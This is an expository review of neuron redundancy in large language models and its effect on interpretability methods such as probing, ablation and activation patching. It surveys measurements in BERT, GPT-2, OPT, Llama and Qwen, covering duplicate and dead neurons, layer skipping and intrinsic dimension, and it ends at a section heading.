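# Redundant neurons in large language models and the reliability of activation-based interpretability

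## What neurons are, how their activations are read, and what redundancy means

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It contains many small computing units called neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation, for every piece of text the model processes. Interpretability researchers try to explain how such networks arrive at their outputs, often by recording activations, looking for patterns in them, or overwriting them to see how the prediction changes. Redundancy, which means that a model has several neurons for work that fewer could do, makes this harder because removing one of those neurons may change nothing, and studying one may reveal only part of how the model does the work.

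### The transformer and its neurons

Today's large language models are nearly all transformers. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe the first steps. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own ("unhappiness" can become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and an embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Most of what follows is addition. At each token position the model keeps a running sum, the residual stream, and each layer adds two vectors to it, one from an attention block and one from an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron; some authors call it the feed-forward block). If r is the stream as it enters a layer, a the attention output and m the MLP output, then the stream leaves the layer as

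r′ = r + a + m

After the last layer, a matrix converts the sum into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

An attention block consists of several attention heads. A head moves information between positions: it computes a weight for each position up to the current one and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the current position's stream. An MLP block has no access to other positions and works on one vector at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as a sum over neurons. Each neuron has an input vector w and an output vector v. Given the stream x at some position (after a rescaling step), the neuron takes the value

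n = g(w · x)

where g is a fixed nonlinear function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. The block then adds n × v to the stream for each of its neurons. So w settles what the neuron responds to, v settles what it does to the prediction, and n, the activation, sets the amount.

Most recent models use a gated version. The neuron gets a second input vector u, the gate, and its activation becomes

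n = Swish(u · x) × (w · x)

Swish(z) is close to zero when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is strongly positive. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with this design. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron can take large values of either sign. The same neuron can therefore add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another, and a researcher who looks only at its highest values will miss the contexts where it subtracts.

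Strictly, a neuron is this number n, one coordinate of the hidden layer inside the MLP block, taken after the nonlinearity and, where there is a gate, after gating. Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model used in many of the experiments, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in all.

Activations are read in the hidden layer because its nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the coordinates what the literature calls a privileged basis. Without the nonlinearity, one could rotate the coordinates, undo the rotation in the next matrix and leave the output unchanged, so no single coordinate would mean anything in particular. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the units in Llama-3.1-8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. They needed about a hundred times fewer units when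 they used hidden-layer neurons than when they used coordinates of the MLP block's output.

Older studies use "neuron" more loosely. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) applies the term to a single dimension of any component's output, which gives 768 neurons per layer in BERT base, a 2018 language model. Redundancy measured across those dimensions may not carry over to MLP neurons.

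A privileged basis makes individual neurons more likely to have an interpretable meaning, but doesn't guarantee it. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Each feature is then spread over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many features. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not divide naturally into architectural parts such as neurons or heads. Polysemanticity is easily confused with redundancy, a separate problem in which many neurons perform the same function.

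### What goes in and what comes out

Activation-based analysis is any method that infers what a model computes from the values its units take, or from changing those values.

The simplest method is to collect a neuron's top-activating examples, which are the passages in a large body of text on which its activation is highest. A person then reads them and guesses at a common theme. The guess is limited by what the text contains. Sajjad and colleagues describe a neuron that seemed to respond to horse racing. Another team then generated new sentences to increase its activation and found that it responded to racing in general.

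A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a property of the input, such as whether a word is a plural noun, from the model's activations. Training produces one weight per neuron, and many studies use these weights to rank neurons by importance. However, the ranking depends on how the probe is trained. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes most of them to zero and leaves only a few neurons, while a penalty on their squares spreads weight over whole groups. An accurate probe shows that the activations carry the information, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that the model may never use it.

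Attribution scores come closer to use. The input is a prompt and some quantity computed from the output; the result is a number for every neuron at once. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, multiply activation by gradient:

score = | n × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂n |

Here ŷ is the token the model rates most probable. The product is a first-order estimate of how much setting n to zero would change log p(ŷ). It takes a single backward pass to compute, but it can understate a neuron's contribution. Where the output has levelled off as a function of n, the gradient is close to zero, even if the output changed a lot at smaller values of n. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline value of n to its actual value.

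Ablation replaces the activations of a unit or set of units and measures the effect on the output instead of estimating it. The replacement can be zero, the average over a dataset, or the value the unit takes on some other input (resampling). The choice matters because some replacements can create combinations of activations that no input produces. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle, so replacing both with their averages puts them at its centre. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites the same concern about both zeros and averages as the reason to use resampling.

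Activation patching is a form of resampling in which the replacement activation comes from a deliberately chosen prompt. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". They run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. Then they run it on the Colosseum prompt, replace one activation with the saved one, and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows which differences between the two runs affect the output. The method doesn't detect components that behave the same way on both prompts, including any that establish that the answer should be a city.

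### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching works in two directions between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version of it. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the activation was necessary. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the activation was sufficient to restore it.

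Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the results of noising (putting a corrupted activation into a clean run) and denoising (putting a clean activation into a corrupted run) don't imply each other. If component C switches on only when A and B are both on, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising just one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If C switches on when either A or B is on, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising just one has no effect. A redundant pair behaves like this second case, so the usual method of removing one component at a time misses it.

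Patching a late component with its activation from a clean run can restore a behaviour that the component isn't sufficient to produce by itself, because the activation also carries the results of earlier computation. A stricter test of sufficiency keeps a set of units and removes everything else within a stated scope. Shilov and colleagues apply it to six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, one in each of six layers, that raise the probability of words beginning with a vowel after "an". They measure damage as KL divergence, a measure of how much the next-token probabilities changed, with zero meaning no change. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. The divergence was 0.053 when they kept the six, along with four neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts, and zeroed every other MLP neuron in those layers. They also zeroed all the MLP neurons in those layers, which gave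 3.15, to check that the prediction needed the layers, since otherwise any set of neurons would look sufficient.

The six neurons are therefore necessary as a group and, within those layers, sufficient. The sufficiency claim is limited to those layers because all the attention heads and the other 26 MLP blocks were still running. Removing any single neuron does almost no damage, however, so Shilov and colleagues call the arrangement "redundant voting".

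Circuit research, which looks for the subset of a model's units or connections that carries out a behaviour, uses related measures under other names. Arora and colleagues define a circuit's faithfulness as the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated, measured from a baseline in which all units are ablated, and its completeness as the share that remains when the circuit itself is ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. The two measures can identify sets of very different size. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), cutting the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four models studied, although the circuits sufficient for the task were often large and spread out.

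### Five claims under one word

In a 2020 study of pretrained language models, Sajjad and colleagues report that 85% of neurons were redundant and that at least 92% could be removed when the aim was a single downstream task. The first figure refers to neurons that resemble other neurons, and the second to neurons that a task can do without. The literature also uses "redundancy" in at least three other senses.

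*Duplicate neurons* have strongly correlated activations. Researchers identify them by correlating pairs of neurons over a large body of text. The text needs to be varied because different neurons can behave similarly on a narrow sample, as in Mueller's hypothetical example of a neuron for geographical terms and a neuron for political terms that look much alike on a set of questions about countries. Even perfect duplicates may not be expendable. If two neurons in a layer always take the same value n, their joint contribution is n × (v₁ + v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are their output vectors. Deleting one neuron removes its output vector, and the two vectors may point in quite different directions. An engineer could delete the second neuron without changing the layer's output only by first adding v₂ to v₁.

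A neuron is *dispensable* for a task if removing it doesn't hurt performance on that task. Researchers test this by ablating the neuron and measuring performance, which doesn't show whether other neurons duplicate it. A neuron that helps complete HTML closing tags is presumably dispensable on an arithmetic test, even if no other neuron does the same job, but it may be vital on a test of web pages. Neurons that are dispensable individually may also matter as a group. Each of the six "an" neurons is nearly dispensable alone, but the six together are not. In other cases, a group of neurons can be removed together with little loss. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) cites work on "diffuse redundancy", in which random subsets of a layer's neurons support a downstream task almost as well as the full layer. This can happen even if no two neurons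 are alike.

*Backup components* contribute little in normal operation but more after another unit is removed. Showing this requires measuring the same unit in the intact model and again after removing its partner. The known cases are mostly attention heads. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", certain heads in GPT-2 supply "Mary", and when researchers ablate them, other heads contribute more. Philosophers of causation call this preemption, which Mueller illustrates with Suzy, whose rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have. A backup need not be a duplicate, since it may be inactive exactly when its partner is active. It also need not replace its partner fully, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups recover about 70% of the lost effect.

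*Alternative sufficient sets* are different groups of units in one model, each of which can produce the same behaviour. To show that they exist, one would need to find two groups that each pass a sufficiency test on the same inputs and within the same scope. In the bottle story, this is the case where both rocks land at once. As of 2024, Mueller thought nobody had demonstrated this in a large language model, and suspected that parallel contributions usually add up, in which case removing any one of them would still have a visible effect. The two groups may overlap, so a neuron they share can be necessary even though neither group is. They may also produce the behaviour in different ways, for which biologists have a separate term, degeneracy. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) keeps "redundancy" for interchangeable elements and says that anyone claiming degeneracy should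 test the rival solutions in contexts they were not selected for. This seems fair for neurons too, since two groups that agree on a few hundred similar prompts may behave differently on the next few hundred.

*Surplus parameters* are weights beyond what the model's performance requires. The usual evidence for them is a smaller network that performs about as well, which engineers make by pruning weights from the original or by distillation (training a small model to imitate the large one). Because distillation produces a new network, its success doesn't show whether any neuron in the original was a copy, a backup or idle. Exact duplicates, however, always mean surplus parameters, because folding v₂ into v₁ removes a neuron without changing the outputs.

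If a researcher ablates one of the six "an" neurons and sees no change, she has learned that the model can do without that neuron while the other five are in place, but not that the neuron does nothing. Someone who reads the neuron's top-activating examples and calls it the neuron for "an" has overlooked the other five.

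## How much of a model's activation is duplicated or dispensable

Researchers have counted different things in different models, so there is no single percentage. The figures quoted earlier, 85% of neurons redundant and at least 92% removable for a single task, come from *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, by Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020). That study is now mostly of historical interest because it covers only BERT and XLNet, two models with roughly 110 million parameters each. But Singh and Sajjad (2025) still cite its figures in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, as background to work on models about sixty times larger.

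### BERT and XLNet in 2020

The 2020 study uses "neuron" in the looser sense, to mean one coordinate of a layer's output. Each model has 13 layers (an embedding layer and 12 transformer layers) with 768 output coordinates each, for a total of 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons.

Dalvi and colleagues began with whole layers. They compared every pair by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers arrange the same words in a similar pattern, even if their individual coordinates don't match. Let X and Y hold the activations of two layers, with one row per word and each column's mean subtracted. Then

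CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Neighbouring layers turned out to be very similar, except for the last two. Some of this similarity probably follows from the architecture, since each layer adds to a running sum instead of starting afresh.

For individual neurons, they recorded activations on about 44,000 tokens of text and calculated the correlation r between every pair, including pairs in different layers. They converted it to a distance,

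distance = 1 − |r|

so that two neurons count as close if they rise and fall together or in exact opposition. A clustering algorithm then merged neurons into groups for as long as the average distance between groups stayed below a threshold. The researchers kept one random neuron from each group, trained classifiers on the activations of the survivors, and compared them with classifiers trained on all 9,984. They used eleven tasks. Four involve labelling individual words, for instance with their part of speech, and seven involve judging whole sentences or pairs of sentences.

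The 85% figure comes from a distance threshold of 0.7, which left an average of 1,488 BERT neurons and lowered average accuracy only from 88.3% to 88.2%. A distance of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.3. Two neurons correlated at 0.3 share 9% of their variance, so few people would call them copies. A threshold of 0.3, which requires a correlation of about 0.7, removes about half of BERT's neurons, and a threshold of 0.1 removes 19%.

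These shares also depend on the task. At a threshold of 0.3, clustering removed 74% of neurons on the word-level tasks but only 37% on the sentence-level ones. For the sentence-level tasks, the researchers had first fine-tuned BERT on each task and used only the token that summarizes the sentence. Dalvi and colleagues report that clustering can remove 92% of XLNet's neurons, but that average covers only the four word-level tasks. Over all eleven tasks, their detailed results give an average of about 85%, the same as for BERT.

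There are two more reasons for caution. About 95% of the clusters (at the 0.3 threshold) lie within one layer or span adjacent layers, and a coordinate of the running sum may correlate with its counterpart one layer up because most of the sum hasn't changed, a link that hidden MLP neurons don't have. Also, a good score for the neurons that were kept doesn't prove that they can substitute for the ones removed, since with diffuse redundancy a random subset might have done nearly as well. On one of the grammatical labelling tasks, accuracy rose after clustering from 89.8% to 91.6%, presumably because a classifier with nearly 10,000 inputs overfits its training data.

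The claim that at least 92% of neurons are removable for a downstream task comes from a different procedure. For each task, Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier on all the activations, ranked neurons by the classifier's weights, and looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that kept 97% of the full accuracy. They needed the most neurons, 750 (7.5%), for dividing sentences into phrases with BERT. Part-of-speech tagging took 290, and recognizing duplicate questions took only 10. They then combined clustering and ranking with a step that picks the lowest adequate layer, and report that the whole procedure keeps 97% of performance with at most 10% of the neurons. Some tasks lost more than 3%, however. For example, XLNet's accuracy on sentiment fell from 92.4% to 87.5%.

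A model may use neurons that a classifier trained on its activations can do without. In the ranking experiments, BERT ran intact and the classifier ignored most of its activations. The ten neurons that suffice for matching questions come from a model already fine-tuned on that task, so the rest of the network may well have computed the answer and encoded it in those few neurons. Deleting the other 9,974 from the model would presumably destroy the information in the ten as well. Dalvi and colleagues also looked for only one small set per task, and when neurons are correlated, the choice of which to keep is partly arbitrary.

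The layer-picking step does reduce how much of the model has to run, because the layers above the chosen one are not needed. For part-of-speech tagging, it cut the parameters in use from 110 million to 37 million, and the full procedure lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 93.9%. This shows that BERT's upper layers are dispensable for tagging, which is a much narrower claim than saying they are redundant.

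### Near-duplicates in GPT-2 and later models

The best evidence on duplicates among MLP neurons in the strict sense comes from Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They mainly studied whether models that differ only in their random starting weights (their seed) develop the same neurons. They used five versions of GPT-2 medium, which has 98,304 neurons. For each neuron in one version, they calculated its correlation with every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens, and kept the best match from each.

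With so many candidates, some will correlate fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after randomly rotating each layer's activations, which mixes the neurons together, and used the best correlation they found as a baseline. They called a neuron universal if the correlations of its matches exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5 on average. About 1.3% of neurons (1,253) passed. The share was nearly the same in another small model, Pythia-160M, and about 4% in GPT-2 small.

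When Gurnee and colleagues examined the universal neurons, they kept finding near-duplicates inside a single model, though universality is a relation between models and doesn't by itself make a neuron redundant. Several neurons would respond to the same word or letter, and 105 responded to the special token that marks the start of a text. These 105 seem wasteful because activations in GPT-2 depend only on the current token and earlier ones, so the opening token produces identical activations every time. Any of the 105 that share a layer together add the same fixed vector at that position in every text, and one neuron with a suitable output vector could add it instead.

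But Gurnee and colleagues found very few duplicates when they compared neurons' weights instead of their activations. Some neurons that respond to "an" respond differently depending on whether it stands alone, begins a longer word such as "anagram", or sits in the middle of one. They suggest that apparent duplicates may respond alike to common inputs but differently to rare ones, or compute the same thing with independent errors that average out. If they are right about the rare inputs, a correlation over ordinary text will overstate how interchangeable these neurons are, because common inputs dominate the correlation.

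Singh and Sajjad provide more recent counts in a study of quantization (storing a model's weights at lower precision). They looked for pairs of neurons in the same layer with a correlation of at least 0.8, ignoring sign. At full precision, they found 907,352 pairs in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and 21,644 in Llama-2-7B. If the Llama count covers the three layers they sampled, each with 11,008 neurons, it represents only roughly one in 8,400 possible pairs.

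A count of pairs is a poor measure of how many neurons have duplicates, because a group of k neurons that all correlate with one another contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs. About 210 such neurons could produce the Llama figure and about 1,350 the Phi-2 figure, while the same number of pairs scattered across a layer would involve far more neurons. The text was also narrow. It consisted of yes/no questions with the same instruction to answer "True or False", and neurons that respond to parts of that instruction could correlate without having much else in common. Storing the weights in 8 bits lowered the Phi-2 count by 17% and raised the Llama count by 11%, so the count isn't a very stable property of a model either.

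### Neurons that never activate

The most obviously dispensable neurons are those that never activate. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for these dead neurons in OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, legal text and other material through the models. OPT uses the ReLU nonlinearity, which turns negative inputs into zero, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never activated on this text.

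The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. The 350-million-parameter model had none, which Voita and colleagues link to a difference in where it applies normalization. They also say that some neurons may respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in their text. The 70% figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of neurons in those layers that can never activate.

They found less duplication among the living neurons than the GPT-2 results might suggest. Many neurons in the early layers detect particular tokens, but each layer's detectors mostly cover different tokens from those in the layers below. In the 66-billion-parameter model, no layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000. In the smallest model, ten neurons in the second layer respond to position in the text, with patterns that are alike except for a shift. Together these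 neurons cover every position and none is spare, though they could be mistaken for copies if judged only by the shape of their patterns.

Dead neurons seem to be rare in the gated models that have since replaced designs like OPT. Singh and Sajjad counted a neuron in OPT-6.7B as dead if its activation was exactly zero on all their data. The other models they studied don't use ReLU and may never produce an exact zero, so for those they required only that the activation always stay between −0.1 and 0.1. In the first layer, 23% of neurons were dead in OPT-6.7B and 22% in Phi-2, which has neither ReLU nor gating. The figures for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B were 0.05% and 0.02%, and Qwen2.5, at 3 and 7 billion parameters, had none. Singh and Sajjad suspect that the activation function explains the difference. For the gated models, they seem to have measured the output of that function before the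 multiplication that gives the neuron's final value, so a neuron they counted as alive could still contribute very little. They also sampled only the first, middle and last layers, so the layers in between could contain more dead neurons.

### Removing neurons from current models

The most direct way to find out whether a neuron is dispensable is to delete it. In a gated MLP, this means removing a column of the gate matrix, a column of the up matrix and a row of the down matrix, as *Multi-Objective Structured Pruning of LLMs for Latency and Model Size Optimization* (2026) describes. These are the neuron's vectors u, w and v from the previous section. Deleting them has the same effect on the output as permanently setting the neuron's activation to zero. However, engineers often train a model further after pruning it, and a good result then shows that the remaining neurons can be trained to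 compensate for the missing ones, not that the missing ones did nothing.

A model can also depend heavily on a few neurons even when a large share of its neurons can be removed. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking only three neurons made a 72-billion-parameter model collapse, raising its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by up to 20 orders of magnitude. It also reports small critical sets of neurons in all 21 models it covers, with performance dropping abruptly once these sets are disrupted. The paper counts over 1.1 billion neurons in the 72-billion-parameter model, so it must include many units besides MLP neurons, of which Llama 3.1 70B, a model of similar size, has about 2.3 million. Even so, a claim that 90% of neurons are removable is incomplete unless it specifies which 90%.

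Attribution gives a rough estimate of how many neurons matter for one kind of task. For each yes/no question, Singh and Sajjad used integrated gradients to score the neurons in a layer and selected those above 80% of the layer's highest score. They then pooled the selected neurons across all the questions. In the middle layer, the pool contained 11% of the neurons in Llama-2-7B and 34% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The rest are not necessarily dispensable. A thousand neurons that each score a tenth as much as the top one would all be excluded, but removing them together could do a great deal of damage.

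### Removing layers, and easy versus hard tasks

Experiments on whole layers reach larger models. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and ten school-level maths problems from the benchmark GSM8K. They ran each problem normally, then ran it again while skipping one layer, so that the residual stream passed through unchanged. For every later layer they calculated

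effect = ‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

where c is the vector that the later layer adds to the stream in the normal run and c′ is what it adds after the skip. They kept the largest value over all tokens and problems, in case some layers matter only occasionally.

When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the first half of the model, the later layers changed considerably. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later layers much less, but it still changed the model's output for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They also skipped late layers only at earlier positions in the text and looked at the predictions that followed. Those predictions barely changed, except when they skipped a few layers at the very top. The late layers seem to adjust the prediction of the next token without producing much that later tokens need, so whether they count as dispensable depends on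 whether a researcher measures the prediction for the current token or those for later tokens.

How much of a model is dispensable also depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with no significant loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but could not do the same for maths. One possible reason is that maths answers are longer. If damage to the model gave every token a 1% chance of going wrong, a one-letter answer would be unaffected 99% of the time, but a 100-token solution only 37% of the time. A test with short answers can therefore make a layer look more dispensable than it is.

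Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found that Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters use roughly the same depth for easy and hard problems. They estimated how far up a model new computation continues before the layers begin only to strengthen what is already in the residual stream. The estimates were similar for commonsense sentence completion, the GSM8K problems, and AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians. This doesn't contradict the pruning result, because the same layers may be at work on easy and hard problems, with hard ones leaving less room for error.

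Hu and colleagues' estimates of the share of idle layers vary widely with the method. One method finds the point where the vectors that layers add to the residual stream begin, on average, to point in the same direction as the stream. In the 32-billion-parameter base model, 27% to 31% of the layers come after that point. Another method converts the stream at each layer directly into token probabilities and finds where the five likeliest tokens start to overlap with the final five. Only 3% to 6% of the layers come after that point. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable. Neither method tests how well the model performs the task with layers removed.

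The largest models in these studies have around 70 billion parameters, but the largest in which correlated neurons were counted directly have 7 billion. Applying any of the percentages to the largest commercial models is extrapolation. The table shows what counts as redundant in each measurement.

| Measurement | What counts as redundant | Result | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering (Dalvi and colleagues) | Output coordinates with an average correlation of about 0.3 or more | 85% in BERT | Whether the model itself needs them; MLP neurons |
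| Ranking by a classifier (Dalvi and colleagues) | Output coordinates that a trained classifier can ignore while keeping 97% of its accuracy | At least 92% for each task | Whether the model uses them; whether other small sets work |
| Comparison within a model (Gurnee and colleagues) | MLP neurons that respond to the same token | 105 for the start-of-text token, but few literal duplicates by weight | What happens when someone removes them |
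| Correlated pairs (Singh and Sajjad) | Pairs in one layer with a correlation of at least 0.8 | 907,352 in Phi-2 and 21,644 in Llama-2-7B | How many separate neurons the pairs involve; varied text |
| Dead neurons (Voita and colleagues) | MLP neurons that never activate on 20 million tokens | Over 70% in some layers of OPT-66B | Rarer text; gated models |
| Layer skipping (Csordás and colleagues) | Layers whose absence hardly affects later layers or later tokens | Most of the second half of Llama 3.1 70B | Task accuracy; single neurons |
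| Layer removal (Gromov and colleagues, as cited by Csordás and colleagues) | Layers whose removal leaves exam scores intact | Half the layers, but not for maths | Which neurons in those layers matter |
| Effective depth (Hu and colleagues) | Layers that mainly strengthen what is already in the stream | 3% to 31% of Qwen2.5-32B, depending on the method | The loss in accuracy after removal |

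## Whether redundancy grows with model size

If redundancy changed predictably with model size, researchers could estimate it in the largest models by measuring small ones. To look for such a pattern, they have measured how few numbers they need to adjust to train models of different sizes, and how many neurons they can remove from layers of different widths. On most of these measures, larger networks look more redundant. But hardly any of the experiments count neurons inside language models, and the few that do show no clear trend.

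### Intrinsic dimension

A network usually has many settings of its weights that solve a task equally well. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, illustrate this with a toy problem about 1,000 numbers. The first hundred must add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on through ten groups. These are ten constraints, so from any solution there are 990 independent directions in which one can move without breaking any of them. Li and colleagues define

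intrinsic dimension = D − s

where D is the number of adjustable numbers (1,000) and s is the dimension of the set of solutions (990). The toy problem therefore has an intrinsic dimension of 10. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) turns the same idea into a formal definition, the codimension of the solution set, which is the number of dimensions by which the set falls short of the whole space.

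Nobody can calculate s directly for a real network, so Li and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension by restricting training to a random subspace:

θ = θ₀ + P × z

Here θ₀ holds the network's starting weights, z is a short vector of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns. Training changes only z, which starts at zero. Each number in z moves all the weights at once, in proportions set by P. The researchers repeat the training with increasing d until performance reaches 90% of what ordinary training achieves, and call that value d90. They chose 90% because matching a well-tuned network exactly can take nearly D numbers, and tiny differences in accuracy change the result a lot.

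For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, D was 199,210 and d90 was about 750. Li and colleagues then trained 20 such networks with one to five hidden layers and widths of 50 to 400, so that D ranged from about 40,000 to about 960,000. Across this range d90 changed by a factor of only 1.33, and some of that may be noise. They conclude that every extra weight adds one more dimension to the set of solutions. In this sense redundancy grows almost one for one with size. However, the networks only had to reach a fixed and fairly low standard (90% of digits correct), and extra weights might be less redundant in a network that still had a lot to learn.

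In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to pretrained language models. They used the pretrained weights as θ₀, so d90 became the number of trainable parameters needed to adapt an existing model to a new task. For RoBERTa large (about 355 million parameters), a full random matrix with d = 1,000 would have taken 1.42 terabytes to store, so they used a structured random projection that can be generated as needed. They also gave each layer its own trainable scale. The table gives their results for deciding whether two sentences (MRPC, about 3,700 training examples) or two questions (QQP, about 363,000) mean the same thing.

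| Model | Parameters | d90 for sentences | d90 for questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | about 110 million | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT large | about 340 million | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa base | about 125 million | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa large | about 355 million | 207 | 774 |

In both families the larger model needs fewer numbers. Aghajanyan and colleagues found the same trend on the sentence task across more than a dozen existing models. But RoBERTa base also needs fewer than BERT large, which has almost three times as many parameters, so the way a model was pretrained seems to matter at least as much as its size. The researchers acknowledge that the best experiment would vary the size while keeping the pretraining method the same, but they couldn't afford to run it.

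"Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" isolates the effect of pretraining by following one RoBERTa base model as it is trained from scratch. The paper reports d90, the smallest number of trainable parameters needed to reach 90% of full fine-tuning performance, on six tasks after every 10,000 updates, up to 200,000. d90 fell steadily, although the model never saw the tasks during pretraining. Easier tasks had a lower d90 throughout.

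The 90% criterion is lenient on yes/no tasks like these, where guessing gets half the answers right. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%.

### Reasoning with a handful of trained numbers

Work on larger models has replaced the random projection with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix and trains only the thin matrices. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) measures intrinsic dimension by the number of LoRA parameters a model needs. But even at its smallest setting, LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so it can't measure intrinsic dimensions lower than that.

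Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, found a way to go much lower. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …) Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of W itself (the experiments use the top two), the P matrices are small, random and fixed, and only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on are trainable. Many weight matrices can share the same v. Using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct final answers, Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Its accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems rose from 76% to 91%, and it reached 95% with 120 numbers.

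The task may have been easier to begin with than these figures suggest. In another comparison in the same paper, which takes its baseline from an earlier study, the model already scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training. It reaches 91.8% with 13 trained parameters and 91.7% with full fine-tuning. By the 90% criterion of 2018, the intrinsic dimension would be zero, because 88.2% is more than nine tenths of 91.7%. For a model that starts out this good, the share of the improvement that a small update recovers is more informative. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the model scored 40.3% before training and 55.2% after full fine-tuning. It reached 50.1% with 13 parameters, about two thirds of the gain, and 53.2% with 196, or 87% of the gain.

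The size trend from 2020 appears here too. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 16 trained numbers recovered only about 29% of the gain on the same benchmarks, and 252 recovered about 80%. Across the Qwen2.5 family, larger models reached 95% of their best performance with fewer trained numbers in absolute terms. Morris and colleagues suggest that trillion-parameter models may be trainable for many tasks with a handful. This is an extrapolation, since their experiments covered only maths tasks and models of up to about 8 billion parameters.

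The number also depends on the training method. When Morris and colleagues trained the same Qwen model to imitate worked solutions instead of rewarding it for correct answers, training 13 numbers raised its accuracy on GSM8K only to 83%, and training 120 raised it to 84%. They argue that this is because a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, while a worked solution trains the model on every detail of the wording, relevant or not. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights along few directions, and proposes that this is partly because the model trains on text it generates itself.

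Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same result. Morris and colleagues say Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They also theorize that training 13 parameters can be enough because the model already has the knowledge it needs, and training only changes its style, for instance by making it write longer answers.

### Why this doesn't reveal duplicate neurons

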